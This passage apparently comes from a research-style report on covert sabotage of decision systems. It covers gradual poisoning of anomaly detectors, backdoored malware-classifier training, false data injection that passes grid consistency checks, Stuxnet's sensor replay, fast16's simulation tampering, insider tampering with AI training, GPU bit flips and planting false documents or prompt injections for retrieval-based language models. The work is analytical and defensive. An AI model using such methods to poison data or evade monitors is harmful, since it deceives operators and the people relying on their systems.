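### How much effort the attacker needs

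These experiments show that slow attacks can work, but not how far an attacker can get in general. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) derives limits for one simple type of detector. The detector averages its training data to find a centre and raises an alarm for anything farther from it than a fixed radius, r. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector completely and can add data but not change existing data. The attacker's best strategy is then to place every new point exactly at distance r from the centre, in the direction of the planned attack.

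Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii, and let n be the number of points in the detector's memory. If n stays constant, each malicious point moves the centre by r/n, so the number of points the attacker needs is

i = n × D

If the detector keeps every point it has ever accepted, each new point has less weight than the one before. The attacker then needs at least

i = n × (e^D − 1)

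which grows exponentially with distance. Nelson and Joseph had already shown this in 2006. The bank's rule is the constant-memory case in one dimension, with n = 1/λ = 20 and a radius of $60. The table compares it with an ever-growing memory that also starts with 20 payments.

| Movement of the baseline | Payments needed, constant memory | Payments needed, ever-growing memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
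| $60 | 20 | at least 35 |
| $120 | 40 | at least 128 |
| $180 | 60 | at least 382 |
| $300 | 100 | at least 2,949 |

The ever-growing memory is hard for an attacker to shift because any change to it is slow. After 1,000 payments, a new one has a weight of only 0.001, so the baseline barely responds if the customer's habits change. Kloft and Laskov point out that this defeats the purpose of updating it. They also tried other rules for choosing which old point to discard, including replacing the point most similar to the new one, but the attacker's effort still grew only linearly.

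The exponential formula gives hardly any protection over short distances. Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 genuine requests to a web server and 20 classes of known attack. In one set of tests, the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. With 1,000 points in memory, moving the centre by 0.18 radii takes 180 malicious points if the memory stays the same size and at least 198 if it keeps growing.

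Limiting the attacker's share of the data works better. Suppose a fraction ν of the incoming points is malicious and the rest are honest, with an average at the original centre. Malicious points always push the centre by the same amount, but honest points pull it back harder the farther it has moved. The push and pull balance when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the data can therefore move the centre by an average of about 0.053 radii, however long they continue. For the 20 classes of web attack, the share an attacker needed ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov simulated one attack for which the formula predicted 15.2%. The attack failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

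This result assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. In practice, as the centre moves, the detector rejects some honest points that now fall outside the radius, so they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose monitoring the false alarm rate. The operator holds new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate, and stops updating if the rate exceeds a threshold such as 0.5%. With that threshold, an attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centre by at most about 0.058 radii on average, slightly more than in the earlier result.

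The limit on the attacker's share doesn't help with the bank's account baseline, because whoever controls the account makes all of its payments. A baseline shared by thousands of customers would be much harder to move, but it would describe each customer less precisely. The proof also assumes that the average of honest data stays the same, in which case the operator would have little reason to update the detector. When honest behaviour is changing too, a false alarm could come from the attacker's influence or from the change itself.

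Some detectors may be harder to mislead gradually than this simple one. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied detectors for industrial control systems that use autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and try to reconstruct it. They were more optimistic about resistance to gradual poisoning. One possible reason is that physical processes link a plant's sensors, so an attacker has to change many readings consistently.

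### Poisoning the drift detector

Malware analysts can't examine every new file, so some systems use a drift detector to rank files by how much they differ from the training data. Analysts inspect the highest-ranked files, and the system adds them to the next training set. An attacker therefore wants the files meant to poison the training data to look unusual enough to be selected, but the malware sent later to look ordinary.

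In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on a malware classifier and its drift detector, using Windows and Android programs. To succeed, malware had to be classified as harmless and stay out of the files the drift detector picked for inspection, usually the top 500. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data and used it to build substitute models.

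Larger changes to the malware generally worked better against the classifier alone. On the Windows data, one version of the attack succeeded 78% of the time with small changes and 100% with large ones. Adding a drift detector called CADE could reverse this pattern. CADE uses an autoencoder to place files in a compressed space and measures how far each file is from the centres of the harmless and malicious groups. Large changes made the malware unlike anything in the training data, so CADE was more likely to send it to an analyst.

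For the poisoning attack, the researchers planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to harmless programs without changing their correct labels. The trigger was the same modification they had used without poisoning, so comparing the results shows how much the poisoning added. With small changes to Android programs, poisoning raised the attack's success rate against the classifier from about 72% to about 87%. With the largest changes to Windows programs, poisoning added nothing because the modification alone succeeded at least 95% of the time.

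More poison sometimes made the attack less successful when the malware also had to get past the drift detector. An autoencoder has to keep files distinct to reconstruct them, and Yang and colleagues argue that it runs out of room near the harmless centre as poisoned files accumulate. It then places files with the trigger farther away. In one test on Windows programs with a small autoencoder, their average distance rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, it fell from 0.63 to 0.59. This protection is a side effect of the network's size, so operators shouldn't rely on it.

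The experiment covered only one round of retraining, and every file added in that round was poisoned, so it can't show whether an attacker could gradually skew the system by adding a few poisoned files at a time over many months, as in the boiling-frog attack.

### Learning from its own mistakes

Some systems reduce their need for expert labels by training on their own predictions. *ADAPT* (2025) uses this method, called pseudo-labeling, to keep malware classifiers up to date. If the classifier wrongly predicts that a new file is harmless, the file can enter the next training set with that label and make the same mistake more likely. *ADAPT* notes that an attacker could plant files to exploit this, and describes defending against such targeted poisoning as an open problem.

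The bank's unreported frauds create a similar feedback loop. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 frauds of one kind and the screen misses 100. If customers report 90 of those, the other ten (1% of all attempts) enter the training data as legitimate payments. If a fraud ring instead uses accounts it opened under invented names, nobody complains, and all 100 (10%) enter as legitimate unless the bank discovers the fraud some other way before it retrains. The new model is then likely to miss more frauds of that kind.

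## False inputs that pass the consistency checks

An attacker can make even a well-trained model decide wrongly by changing its inputs, because the model then responds to a situation that doesn't exist. Operators guard against faulty sensors by taking more measurements than they need and checking that the readings agree. False data injection gets past this check by making the false readings agree too. Researchers have worked out exactly when this is possible in a simplified model of an electricity grid.

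### Three meters and a residual

A grid's control centre receives readings from a large number of meters, and some of them are always slightly wrong. A program called a state estimator combines the readings into a single picture of the grid. Operators use it to plan for equipment failures, for example by deciding to raise a generator's output. The usual simplified model is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, e is the list of their errors, and x is the state, a list of n unknown numbers from which engineers can calculate every power flow in the grid. H is a table of numbers that converts a state into the readings that state should produce. Engineers calculate H from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

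With more meters than unknowns, no state fits every reading exactly. The estimator finds the best-fitting state, x̂, by least squares, the method used to fit the line to the bearing readings, and gives more weight to more precise meters. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and the readings x̂ predicts. The control centre raises an alarm if the size of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold, τ.

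Suppose three equally precise meters measure the same quantity and read 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0. With only one unknown, H is a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average, 10.0. If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the operator accepts a false alarm in 1% of checks, τ is about 0.30.

| Readings | Estimate | Size of residual | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 (honest) | 10.0 | 0.14 | No |
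| 10.1, 9.9, 12.0 (one shifted by 2) | 10.67 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12.1, 11.9, 10.0 (two shifted by 2) | 11.33 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12.1, 11.9, 12.0 (all shifted by 2) | 12.0 | 0.14 | No |

Shifting all three meters by 2 makes the estimate wrong by 2 but doesn't change the residual, whereas shifting only one meter by 2 makes the residual more than ten times larger.

When the attacker shifts two meters, the alarm sounds, but the reading farthest from the estimate is the correct one. An operator who discards it is left with the two false readings, 12.1 and 11.9, which agree. Power engineers knew that bad readings could combine like this and had developed ways to identify them. But those methods all start from the same residual test, so they don't run if the residual looks normal.

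Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the attack in the last row works for any grid the linear model describes. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimated state by c, which can be any list of n errors. They add Hc to the readings, which is how much the readings would change if the state really had changed by c. The best estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

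(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones also pass, however large c is. In the three-meter example, c is 2 and Hc adds 2 to every reading.

Dán and Sandberg explain in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that the false readings don't trigger the alarm because they match a state the grid could really be in, and the alarm responds only to readings that stray too far from any possible state. They add that power engineers had long known this test misses certain errors. A method for producing such errors deliberately first appeared in 2009.

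False readings can pass a consistency check even when the meters measure different things. Suppose 50 megawatts flow into a junction and leave on two lines, 30 on one and 20 on the other, with a meter on each of the three flows. An attacker can raise the inflow reading to 55 and the first outflow reading to 35 without touching the third meter, and the readings will still balance.

### How much access the attack takes

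The attacker needs to know H and to control enough of the readings. In a longer article with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) are more cautious about both requirements than they were in 2009. Daily maintenance and unexpected outages often change the grid's configuration, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice a problem before they act on a false estimate.

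Dán and Sandberg write that grid operators often send measurements without encryption and increasingly connect their control systems to office networks. An attacker who gets into the equipment that transmits a substation's readings may be able to change all of them at once.

An attacker may need to compromise only a few meters. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 buses (the junctions where lines and generators connect) and 1,122 meters. To shift one chosen state variable by a chosen amount, the attacker had to compromise only 10 meters in most cases. It is easier to cause an error when any error will do. An ordinary PC took about a tenth of a second to find an attack of this kind that used at most four meters.

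They also proved that anyone who controls more than m − n meters can always find an attack, whichever meters those are. In the three-meter example, m − n is 2, so the attacker needs all three. The junction has three meters and two unknowns, so m − n is 1 and any two meters are enough.

An attacker who can't reach enough meters can still use the tolerance built into the threshold. An attacker who controls only the third meter in the table can raise its reading by about 0.33 before the alarm sounds, which moves the estimate by 0.11. Liu and colleagues call this a generalized attack and found that it had more impact on large grids than on small ones.

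All of this assumes that the linear model is accurate, and for large grids it isn't. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) argues that the nonlinear equations of a real grid help the operator. An attacker can get past a nonlinear estimator by learning the state it has estimated, but that state is difficult to obtain in practice.

A covert attacker wants to make small changes. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that small false changes can still pass the checks, because a nonlinear grid behaves almost like a linear one close to any given operating point.

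Li and colleagues also study attacks in which a tiny change to the readings produces a large error in the estimate. Suppose one meter measures x₁ + x₂ and another measures x₁ + 1.01x₂. If x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 1, the first reading doesn't change and the second falls by 0.01, which is far less than the ordinary noise in the meters above. An attacker can therefore shift the estimates of both unknowns by 1 by lowering the second reading by 0.01, a change hidden by the noise. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has no plan of the grid but has many past readings, and can infer from them which combinations of changes the meters barely register. They present this as a worst case. The attack should get weaker if the attacker has few past readings, can reach only some of the meters, or relies on data from before the grid changed.

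### Comparing readings over time

The 2009 proof covers a test that uses one set of readings at a time. If all three meters jumped from 10 to 12 between one reading and the next, the change would look suspicious to anyone who compared the two. Li and colleagues point out that attacks of the form Hc can leave patterns over time that machine-learning detectors pick up. An attacker could respond by exploiting the moving-baseline problem again, raising all three meters by 0.01 per reading, a tenth of the normal noise, to reach the same false value after 200 readings.

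Li and colleagues built a detector for the attacks that hide in the noise. It learns which combinations of readings normally stay almost constant and checks them for changes. In simulations on test grids with 14 to 118 buses, it detected attacks that several learning-based detectors had missed. But the same team designed both the attack and the detector, so independent tests would be more convincing.

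### Which meters to protect

If an attacker can't alter certain meters, the false readings elsewhere have to be consistent with the true readings from those meters. When the right meters are protected, no attack of the form Hc is possible. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, by Bobba and colleagues, shows that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Such a set contains as many meters as there are state variables, and its readings together determine the whole state.

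In the three-meter example, one protected meter is enough. The attacker can still shift the other two, but then the alarm sounds, and an operator who knows which meter is protected won't discard it by mistake. The junction needs two protected meters. If the operator protects only the inflow meter, the attacker can raise one outflow reading by 5 and lower the other by 5 without changing the total of 50. A second protected meter on the inflow line wouldn't help, because the operator already knows the inflow.

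A real grid has so many state variables that full protection is expensive, and Dán and Sandberg note that meters capable of encryption seemed to be rare. They therefore developed methods for placing a limited number of protected devices so that an attacker would have to compromise as many meters as possible. Securing a whole substation's transmissions at once is more efficient than securing meters one by one. Complete protection requires every unprotected substation to be next to a protected one, but meeting that condition doesn't guarantee complete protection. Encryption also doesn't help if someone has physically tampered with a meter, because the false reading still arrives intact.

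Bobba and colleagues also consider checking some state variables against an independent source. This doesn't require the operator to secure the original meters, but the independent source has to be one the attacker can't access.

The consequences of a false estimate depend on what the operator does with it. A wrong picture of the grid can lead to an outage, which everyone notices. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* also describes an attack that is much closer to covert sabotage, in which someone repeatedly injects false pricing data, so that generators produce too much power, the grid loses money and power quality suffers.

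### Stuxnet's 21-second recording

The best-documented use of false readings in real sabotage is Stuxnet, malware that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Faking the readings required no equations. The plant's centrifuges, tall rotors spinning at very high speed, were arranged in groups called cascades. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) combines an analysis of the code with what he could learn about the plant, partly from photographs of its control screens.

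Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was an obsolete design that broke often. Iran could build replacements faster than the machines failed, so it accepted the breakage and installed a protection system to contain it. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from its neighbours, and the rest of the cascade kept running. The control screens showed each isolated machine as a grey dot, and these dots were so ordinary that they appear in official press photographs from 2008.

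The early variant of Stuxnet, submitted to a public malware scanner in 2007, took over the controllers of this protection system. It waited for a certain combination of conditions in the plant, then recorded 21 seconds of sensor values. During the attack, it replayed those values in a loop to the plant's control program, so the operators' screens and the software alarms showed normal operation. The control program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves.

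Meanwhile, the malware closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the cascade but couldn't leave, and the pressure rose. Separate pressure controllers should then have opened exhaust valves. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers treated any pressure as normal.

The recorded values came from a working plant, so they were consistent with each other, and the attackers didn't need to calculate anything like Hc. But replayed values repeat exactly, including the noise, and don't respond to anything the operator does. A sensor independent of the infected controllers, or a watermark (a small known variation added to the control signals), might have exposed the replay.

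Langner argues that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early, though not necessarily during the attack. They could have let the pressure rise until the gas turned solid, wrecking hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Instead, the code closely monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges and stopped before that point. A sudden loss would also have set Iran back less than it seems, because it kept at least one spare centrifuge for every two in operation.

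The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) expects more breakage during the attack. The code isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade and left the other 54 exposed to rising pressure. It stopped once the pressure near where gas entered reached five times normal. The institute estimates that this could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges, about 18% of the cascade, or possibly all 54. Even so, it agrees that the attackers may have limited the damage to avoid suspicion. The code attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a module, although the institute says the reason is unclear.

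Both readings are inferences about the attackers' intentions, based on what the code does. The shutdown at a set pressure is good evidence that they wanted to limit the damage, but it is little evidence of how many broken rotors they considered acceptable.

### The later variant had no replay

The later variant of Stuxnet, which changed the speed of the rotors, did not record or replay sensor values. The attackers deployed it in 2009 against a different set of controllers, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010. Many accounts combine the recording with this later attack, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

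Stuxnet raised the speed of centrifuge rotors from about 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute in an attack lasting 15 minutes. About a month later, it sent commands to slow the rotors to 120 revolutions per minute and then speed them back up, over 50 minutes. A rotor shakes at certain speeds on the way down and up, and can break each time it passes through one.

During the attack, the malware suspended the plant's own control program, so any screen that took its speed readings from the controller would have kept showing the last values from before it began. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen display would have looked right. It is unclear whether Natanz had such a display.

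This was a cruder way to hide. Langner thinks experienced engineers would eventually have noticed that the control program stopped for up to an hour at a time, and that staff without ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down and speeding up. He suspects that by then the attackers cared less about being discovered. The institute suggests instead that the attackers changed methods because they wanted to destroy more centrifuges than the valve attack could.

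### How much damage Stuxnet did

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, considered the Stuxnet malware a reasonable explanation. The timing fitted, and the code contained a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, almost exactly that of the IR-1 centrifuge. The highest frequency in the code, 1,410 hertz, would spin the rotor at close to the speed at which it would fly apart.

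They could not establish that Stuxnet was the cause. They found no confirmation that the plant used the types of frequency converter (devices that set motor speed) the malware looked for. Faulty manufacturing was another possibility, though it didn't explain why the centrifuges in the worst-affected module had taken so long to fail. Iran's president said only that a software attack had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of its atomic energy organization claimed Iran had stopped the malware before it did harm.

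Ordinary breakage makes the damage hard to measure. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the plant, told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a year. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak, so that rate would mean nearly 870 failures a year without any attack. Losing about 1,000 in a few months was unusual, but not far above what the plant might lose in a bad year. Production of enriched uranium rose during the same months, but stayed well below what the design should have achieved.

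The effect of the early variant is even less certain. In the plant's initial phase, up to 20% of its centrifuges crashed, which is close to the Institute for Science and International Security's estimate for the valve attack. The institute notes that incompetent operation could also have caused the crashes.

Three years after Stuxnet was discovered, Langner wrote that no outsider knew how many controllers it had infected, and that the problems described in the IAEA's 2009 reports could have had a different cause. He still estimated that Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear programme back by two years. The code is good evidence of what the attackers built and fair evidence of what they wanted, but the harm is hard to estimate because the plant was already losing centrifuges for other reasons.

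### Documents as inputs

Many systems based on language models look up documents before they answer. A search program ranks the documents in a collection by how well they match the question, and the model writes its answer from the top few. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A model with sound weights will still give a wrong answer if it relies on a false document.

Suppose a company uses a model to help its buyers choose suppliers, and for each question the model receives the five best-matching documents from a collection of a million. If an attacker adds five false reports about one supplier, worded to match a question better than any genuine report, the model receives only the false reports for that question. They make up 0.0005% of the collection, but its size offers little protection because they only have to outrank the genuine reports on the same subject.

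Planting false reports differs from poisoning the training data in how long the effect lasts. Five false reports affect only the questions that retrieve them, and deleting them ends the effect without retraining, provided nobody has stored the answers or used them as training data. But the attacker doesn't have to wait for the next round of training, and can add a document shortly before the decision they want to influence.

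Comparing documents works about as well as comparing meters. One false report among the five will probably contradict the other four, but if the attacker wrote all five, they will agree, just as the three shifted meters did. Counting sources doesn't help when several pages copy their claims from the same place. A document with provenance, a verifiable record of where it came from, is the equivalent of a protected meter. The database of medical relationships that Alber and colleagues used to check a model's answers played a similar role.

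Systems that search the open web are more exposed. Anyone can publish a false page, as with training data scraped from the web, but here the page has to rank well in a search rather than make it through the preparation of a training set. Some pages may contain instructions to the model (prompt injection). Others may contain only false claims in ordinary prose, which a filter that looks for instructions will miss.

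It is easier to show that someone published such pages than that the pages changed any answers. A large number of pages would show effort and a leaked plan would show intent, but to measure the effect, an investigator has to ask the same questions repeatedly, both with the pages available to the search program and with them removed. A citation doesn't prove that a page changed the answer, because the model may have cited the page to reject its claim, or might have given the same answer from other sources.

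If a false page changes a model's answer, that doesn't prove the page was written to do so. When only a handful of pages discuss an obscure subject, the search program may return a false one whether or not its author had language models in mind. Experiments in which researchers add false documents to their own collection can measure how the model responds to them, but they don't test whether an outsider could get the documents into someone else's collection and ranked above the genuine ones, which may be the hardest part.

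## Tampering with code, model weights and computation

An attacker who changes the decision logic of the bank's fraud screen can make it approve the wrong payments, even if all the training records and live payment data are genuine. The attacker needs access to the bank's own systems or a supplier's, but the damage can start at once, and no check on the data will reveal it.

### A threshold change that looks like policy

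Suppose the screen scores each payment between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above 0.80. On an average day it blocks 90 of the 100 fraudulent payments, along with 200 legitimate ones. An insider raises the threshold to 0.82, and the screen now blocks 88 fraudulent payments and 170 legitimate ones. These figures are also invented.

The bank might have made this change itself. Suppose a missed fraud costs it $500 and a wrongly blocked payment costs it $40 in staff time and lost business. Two more missed frauds a day cost $1,000, but 30 fewer wrong blocks save $1,200, so the bank gains $200 a day. If a wrong block costs only $20, the bank saves only $600 and loses $400 a day overall. Few banks can measure the cost of an annoyed customer that precisely, so two honest managers could disagree about which threshold is right.

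An investigator who looked only at the results could not tell the insider's edit from a manager's decision. The paperwork would show whether anyone had requested and approved the change. But it would not expose an insider who wins approval for the new threshold by truthfully pointing out at a meeting that it will reduce complaints.

Complaints fall at first because the bank wrongly blocks payments for 30 fewer customers, who would often have called the same day. The bank needs about a month to confirm the two extra frauds. The insider can also easily restore the setting. If the insider raises the threshold every Friday evening and restores it on Monday, anyone who opens the settings file on a Tuesday will find the original 0.80, and only a log of past changes will show what happened.

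### Other places to make the same change

The insider could get exactly the same result without touching the threshold. Many models add up evidence from a payment's details into a sum, s, and convert it to a score with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0.80 corresponds to a sum of 1.39, and a score of 0.82 to a sum of 1.52. Subtracting 0.13 from one constant in the model therefore blocks the same payments as raising the threshold to 0.82, while the threshold in the settings file is still 0.80. An auditor would have to compare the weights with an earlier copy, or notice that every score had dropped a little.

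Other parts of the decision logic offer similar opportunities, and most of the changes have an innocent explanation.

| What the attacker alters | Example in the fraud screen | What an engineer might take it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preprocessing code | A count of each device's payments covers 12 hours instead of 24 | An attempt to make the code faster |
| Training script | The script skips some confirmed frauds of one kind | A filter for duplicate records |
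| Stored weights | One constant is 0.13 lower | The result of the last retraining |
| Software library | A routine returns slightly wrong results for some inputs | A difference between versions |
| Hardware | A memory cell returns a wrong value | An ageing component |

Preprocessing code turns raw records into the numbers a model uses. If the attacker changes this code only on the live servers, a model trained on 24-hour counts will receive 12-hour counts, and a busy device will look about half as busy as it is. The bank's test on held-out payments will still give a miss rate of 10%, because it runs the original code on the training machines. If the attacker changes the code in both places, the model learns from the shorter counts and partly adapts to them. This does less damage, but comparing the test with the live system won't reveal the change because both now use the altered code.

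Tampering with a library affects every program that uses it. If the bank runs a second model to check the first, and both rely on the same library for their arithmetic, they can produce the same wrong answer, as the three shifted meters did. Whoever wrote fast16 seems to have planned for victims who check their results on a second computer.

### fast16 and the altered simulations

*fast16*, published by the security company SentinelOne in April 2026, describes malware with build dates in the summer of 2005, about two years before the early variant of Stuxnet reached a public malware scanner. The malware targeted programs that engineers use to simulate physical processes. When a computer loaded such a program from disk, the malware changed some of its instructions in memory, leaving the stored program and the engineers' data unchanged.

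The malware contained 101 rules for recognising pieces of code and altering them. SentinelOne ran those rules on a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The matches were precision calculation tools for fields such as civil engineering and physics. SentinelOne named three probable targets but could not identify every target. Another security company, Symantec, then confirmed two targets in its analysis, *Fast16*. They were LS-DYNA, one of the three SentinelOne had named, and AUTODYN, a new addition. Both can simulate car crashes, the behaviour of materials and explosions. Symantec concludes that the attackers wanted to spoil simulations used in designing nuclear weapons.

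Symantec found that the tampering began only in full-scale simulations of explosions, and only after certain simulated values had passed limits that other work would not reach. An engineer who simulated a car crash or ran a standard test problem on an infected computer would therefore have got correct results. The method resembles a backdoor, except that nobody had to send a trigger, because the victims triggered the tampering when they ran the simulations the attackers wanted to spoil.

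In some versions the error also grew gradually. In an invented example, the malware leaves a result alone until some quantity in the simulation reaches 100, then reports a share of the true value that falls at a constant rate, to 10% when the quantity reaches 200. The program would report about 95% of the true value at 105 and 91% at 110, so a graph of the results would bend away from the correct curve without a jump. The reductions Symantec found would have ended at between 42% and 1% of the true value, though a simulation might not have run that far.

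SentinelOne described "small but systematic errors", which fits the start of such a gradual change much better than the end. One of the three mechanisms Symantec describes was even less subtle, cutting the result to 10% of normal once triggered and keeping it there.

SentinelOne points out that a victim could have exposed the errors by repeating the calculation on a separate system. But fast16 copied itself to other computers on the same network, so a colleague who repeated the calculation on one of them would probably have got the same wrong answer. It was also built not to leave that network. However, The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) reports that the malware avoided computers with certain security products, so the same simulation should have given the correct result on one of those.

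### What the users of the simulations noticed

It is not known whether the victims believed the false results. SentinelOne suggests that such errors could slow a research programme or degrade engineered systems over time, which assumes that people would act on the results. Symantec is less sure that the errors were subtle enough to go unnoticed. The malware changed single output values without changing related ones, so results that looked reasonable to a layman might have looked inconsistent to an expert.

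Symantec also found a hint that users noticed something was wrong. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the simulation software, and one group for an older version comes after a group for a newer one. If the attackers added groups as they needed them, users may have seen strange results, blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, which the attackers then covered too. This is a guess based on the order of the groups, and the attackers might equally have learned late that part of the team had never upgraded.

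The number of versions is firmer evidence, since it suggests that someone followed the victims' software updates for years and thought the effort worthwhile. The malware stayed hidden for even longer. Somebody uploaded its main file to VirusTotal nearly a decade before SentinelOne's report, and almost no antivirus program flagged it. But we can't tell from the security industry's failure to recognise the file whether engineers trusted their simulations.

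The attackers' identity is also a matter of inference. In 2017 an anonymous group, the Shadow Brokers, leaked hacking tools allegedly used by the Equation Group, a group with suspected ties to the US National Security Agency, according to The Hacker News. The leak included a list of driver names, which helped operators recognise other hackers' software on a computer and avoid clashes. The entry for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". Whoever wrote that knew of fast16 and apparently considered it friendly, which would fit a tool made by the US or an ally. SecurityWeek says only that the malware "may have been developed by the United States".

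The evidence about the victim is similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* names Iran's nuclear programme as the apparent target. SentinelOne notes that public reporting has linked LS-DYNA to suspected Iranian weapons research. But LS-DYNA is commercial software with many users, and neither company's analysis names an infected site.

### The ByteDance intern

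In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). It then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million (Insurance Journal, 2024).

According to ByteDance, as reported by TechNode (2024), Tian tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. The company said the tampering disrupted one research project but did not affect official projects or the rest of its business.

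The court found that Tian had breached his contract. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, and to forfeit all his wages, according to 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*. ByteDance's appeal was still under way in October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

Tian, who denies poisoning anything, gave his version on a podcast that month. He said he had stopped another intern's training jobs about five times over ten days, using a program he had asked GPT to write. He said he did it because that intern kept shutting down other people's jobs and the team's managers did nothing.

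Former colleagues answered with a long report of their own. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) summarises their allegations and stresses that they come from one side. According to the colleagues, the trouble began in March 2024, when an image-generation project kept failing in training. The project recovered after a researcher downloaded a fresh copy of a weights file the team kept in a shared folder, and they say they later found that someone had altered the shared copy.

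A video-generation project then also began to fail. Its training error would suddenly jump or a run would stop, and the same code sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the fault until 30 July. The colleagues accuse Tian of using scripts that replaced files in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and then restored the files' dates and permissions so they appeared unchanged. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) adds that the scripts allegedly imitated hardware faults, and that Tian had not publicly responded to these details by 15 October 2026.

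凤凰网科技 checked the three witnesses named in the report and found that two were joint first authors of the video project. Those two were therefore in a position to know about the failures, but that doesn't establish who caused them or how. ByteDance's account begins three months later than the witnesses' account and mentions only one project. A breach-of-contract finding doesn't necessarily establish which files anyone altered, so the longer and more elaborate campaign remains an allegation.

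If the colleagues are right, the failures were obvious for months and only the cause was hidden. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, just as centrifuges at Natanz often broke, so engineers first looked for a bug or a bad machine. None of the accounts describes a deployed model making worse decisions, so the case is evidence about sabotage of research, and only indirectly about sabotage of a decision system.

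Another company in Beijing discovered outright destruction much sooner. In September 2024 an engineer set a server to delete another department's files. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours, by which time 89 terabytes were gone and the department's AI training had stopped. The engineer said he had thought the files were useless, but prosecutors concluded that he wanted the space for someone else's model. He received a prison sentence of five years and ten months and lost his appeal.

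### Flipping bits in a model's memory

An attacker can also change the weights in the memory of the machine that is using them, without altering any files. Memory stores bits in cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row many times in quick succession, it can disturb the neighbouring rows and flip bits in them, an effect known as Rowhammer. Researchers first found it in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago.

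The memory in graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, is harder to attack. It refreshes its cells more often, which leaves less time to disturb them, and it may contain secret defences. But *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated bit flips on the NVIDIA A6000, a popular workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. An attacker who shares a GPU with the victim could use such flips to damage the victim's model. In the most striking demonstration, a single flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%.

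Flipping a single bit can have a large effect because of how computers store numbers. In a common 16-bit format, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent (the number's rough size) and ten hold the fraction (its finer detail). The effect on a weight of 0.5 depends on which bit flips.

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.5005 |
| Highest bit of the fraction | 0.75 |
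| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 32,768 |

A weight of 32,768 overwhelms almost everything else the model computes. If this happened to the bank's screen, the analysts would notice on the first morning, so a flip this large is of little use to a covert attacker. Changing a well-chosen weight from 0.5 to 0.75 might raise the miss rate by only a percentage point or two. But only certain cells in a given memory chip flip easily, and the attacker needs the right bit of the right weight to be stored in one of them. *GPUHammer* is therefore strong evidence that attackers can alter weights in memory, but much weaker evidence that they can cause a slow decline in the model's performance.

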